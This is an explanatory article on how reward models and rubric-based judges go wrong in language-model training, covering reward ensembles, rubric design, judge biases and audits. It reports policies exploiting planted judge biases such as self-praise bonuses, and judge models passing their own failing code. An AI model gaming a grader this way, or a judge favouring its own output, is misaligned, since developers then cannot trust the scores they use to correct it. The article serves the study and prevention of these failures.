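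Ensembles of five reward models, each pretrained separately, worked best. When they picked summaries by best-of-N sampling, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

However, the ensemble's members made some of the same mistakes. About 8% of replies in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's replies were. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy is far from the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but a shared bias remains and the policy converges on it.

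A cautious ensemble could even work against courteous replies. The three reward functions from the hostility example differ most in how they score the courteous reply, because it is outside the pool. The table shows their combined scores.

| Combined score | s = 0 (not in the pool) | s = 5 | s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −5 | −5 | −9 |
| Mean | −10 | −3.3 | −11.3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −20.8 | −5.7 | −14.6 |

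Subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores penalises disagreement, which here ranks the courteous reply below the most hostile one in the pool. The penalty is a sensible protection against strange replies that exploit a single reward model, but in this case the unfamiliar reply is the one the developer wants. Ensembles also take a lot of compute, since the best ones need several pretraining runs. Building the members from different public language models would take less compute and might make their biases more varied, though they could still share any bias in the comparisons used to train them.

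### Ratings, reasons and rubrics

An absolute rating can show that every reply in a batch was rude, which a ranking can't. If the best reply gets two out of ten for courtesy, the developer knows to look for better ones. A written reason helps when two traits appear together. In the example with clarity and hostility, a comment such as "correct, but sneering" separates the trait the rater liked from the one they didn't. Absolute ratings and written reasons both take more of the raters' time, and neither helps with a bias the raters don't notice.

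If a rubric includes the criterion "does not belittle the user", a courteous reply earns credit for it even if the pool contained no courteous replies. In principle, this deals with all three causes of the fault, provided that somebody writes the criterion and gives it enough weight. If a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine about content and one about tone, a sneering answer that meets eight of the content criteria scores 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 for a courteous answer that meets six.

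Real rubrics mostly reward content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bad.

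They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a language model marking each criterion. When a strong model marked the medical answers, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

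Weak graders were a separate problem. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical runs, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but that model costs much more to run.

A judge's own biases can also affect the scores it gives under a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus for certain words, a set format, blessings or self-praise. They tried each bias on two datasets, and a four-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. It generally did so sooner when replies with the favoured feature were also more likely to succeed at the task. The same link between style and quality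 caused problems in ranked pools. Self-praise did the most damage. The policy trained with that bonus scored 36.1 on a medical test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges for biases that nobody had deliberately introduced. Even when a program could check each criterion, most judges were more likely to overlook failures in their own output than in that of unrelated models. GPT-5 judged 97% of coding criteria correctly, but it wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as other models' failing code. Results were mixed on a medical test with subjective criteria, where several judges were stricter with their own output. Self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than when judges compared two replies directly,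 and about the same as when they gave overall ratings. Using a committee of five judges from different model families reduced it further but did not remove it.

Judging with a rubric therefore reduces the judge's biases but doesn't remove them. This is a concern for tone, because Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that penalise a fault and on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. The risk seems greatest when one model both writes and grades the replies, as in DeepSeek's recent training.

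Developers can watch for such problems during training by comparing the judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and treats a widening gap as a sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge. This check would miss condescension if both judges scored it equally leniently, because the gap would not widen.

### A different starting model

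Filtering hostile text out of the pretraining data would address the problem at its source. A base model that rarely produces hostile text would provide a better pool of outputs to rank and pass fewer hostile associations to the reward model. But filtering requires repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage to redo. It may also make it harder for the reward model to learn that less hostility is better, because that lesson is thought to depend on the language model already representing hostility clearly, and a model trained on very little abusive text may not.

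Filtering the example conversations used in fine-tuning takes far fewer resources and may reduce the risk more. Bhatia and colleagues traced most of the drift in political views to that stage, and Li and colleagues traced most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes to it.

Building a reward model on a different base model is more likely to change the size of a bias than to remove it. *One Bias After Another* tested three Skywork reward models that went through the same training pipeline. The one built on an 8B Qwen model agreed with users' wrong suggestions in 24% of cases, compared with 31% for the one built on an 8B Llama model and 43% for the one built on a 0.6B Qwen model, so model size mattered more here than model family. Switching base models may also reduce performance, if Malik and colleagues are right that PPO works better when the reward model and policy are closely related.

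### Audits before training

Before training a policy, a developer can count how many comparison pairs differ in a trait, score matched pairs that differ only in that trait, and use the covariance formula to predict how common the trait will become. These checks require few resources, and the first would immediately reveal a pool of uniformly hostile outputs.

High benchmark accuracy is less informative because benchmarks also contain stylistic cues. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in the safety section of RewardBench 2, replies with an apologetic refusal were always the preferred ones. A reward model could do well on many of those questions just by scoring apologies higher. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from another benchmark, RM-Bench, where many reward models performed close to chance on hard pairs that control for style.

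Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another fault, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every reply.

For example, suppose a base model writes plain, padded and bluffing answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 1.5. With β = 3, the trained policy gives padded answers 82% of the time and bluffing answers 18% of the time. The developer then removes the 2 points for padding. Bluffing still scores 1.5, so an audit of that score would show no change, but a policy trained on the new scores bluffs in 98% of its answers.

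Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the policy became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. A penalty on insults could likewise produce a more condescending policy. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out replacing one fault with another in this way.

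They recommend testing a correction on what a policy writes under optimisation, using at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the trait in question. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute than full training, but a small N can be misleading. In the earlier example where one hostile reply in a hundred was exceptionally good, picking the best of 16 would cut hostility from 20% to about 3%, while full training at β = 2 would raise it to 88%. Best-of-N sampling would need about 1,000 draws per prompt to show the same rise.
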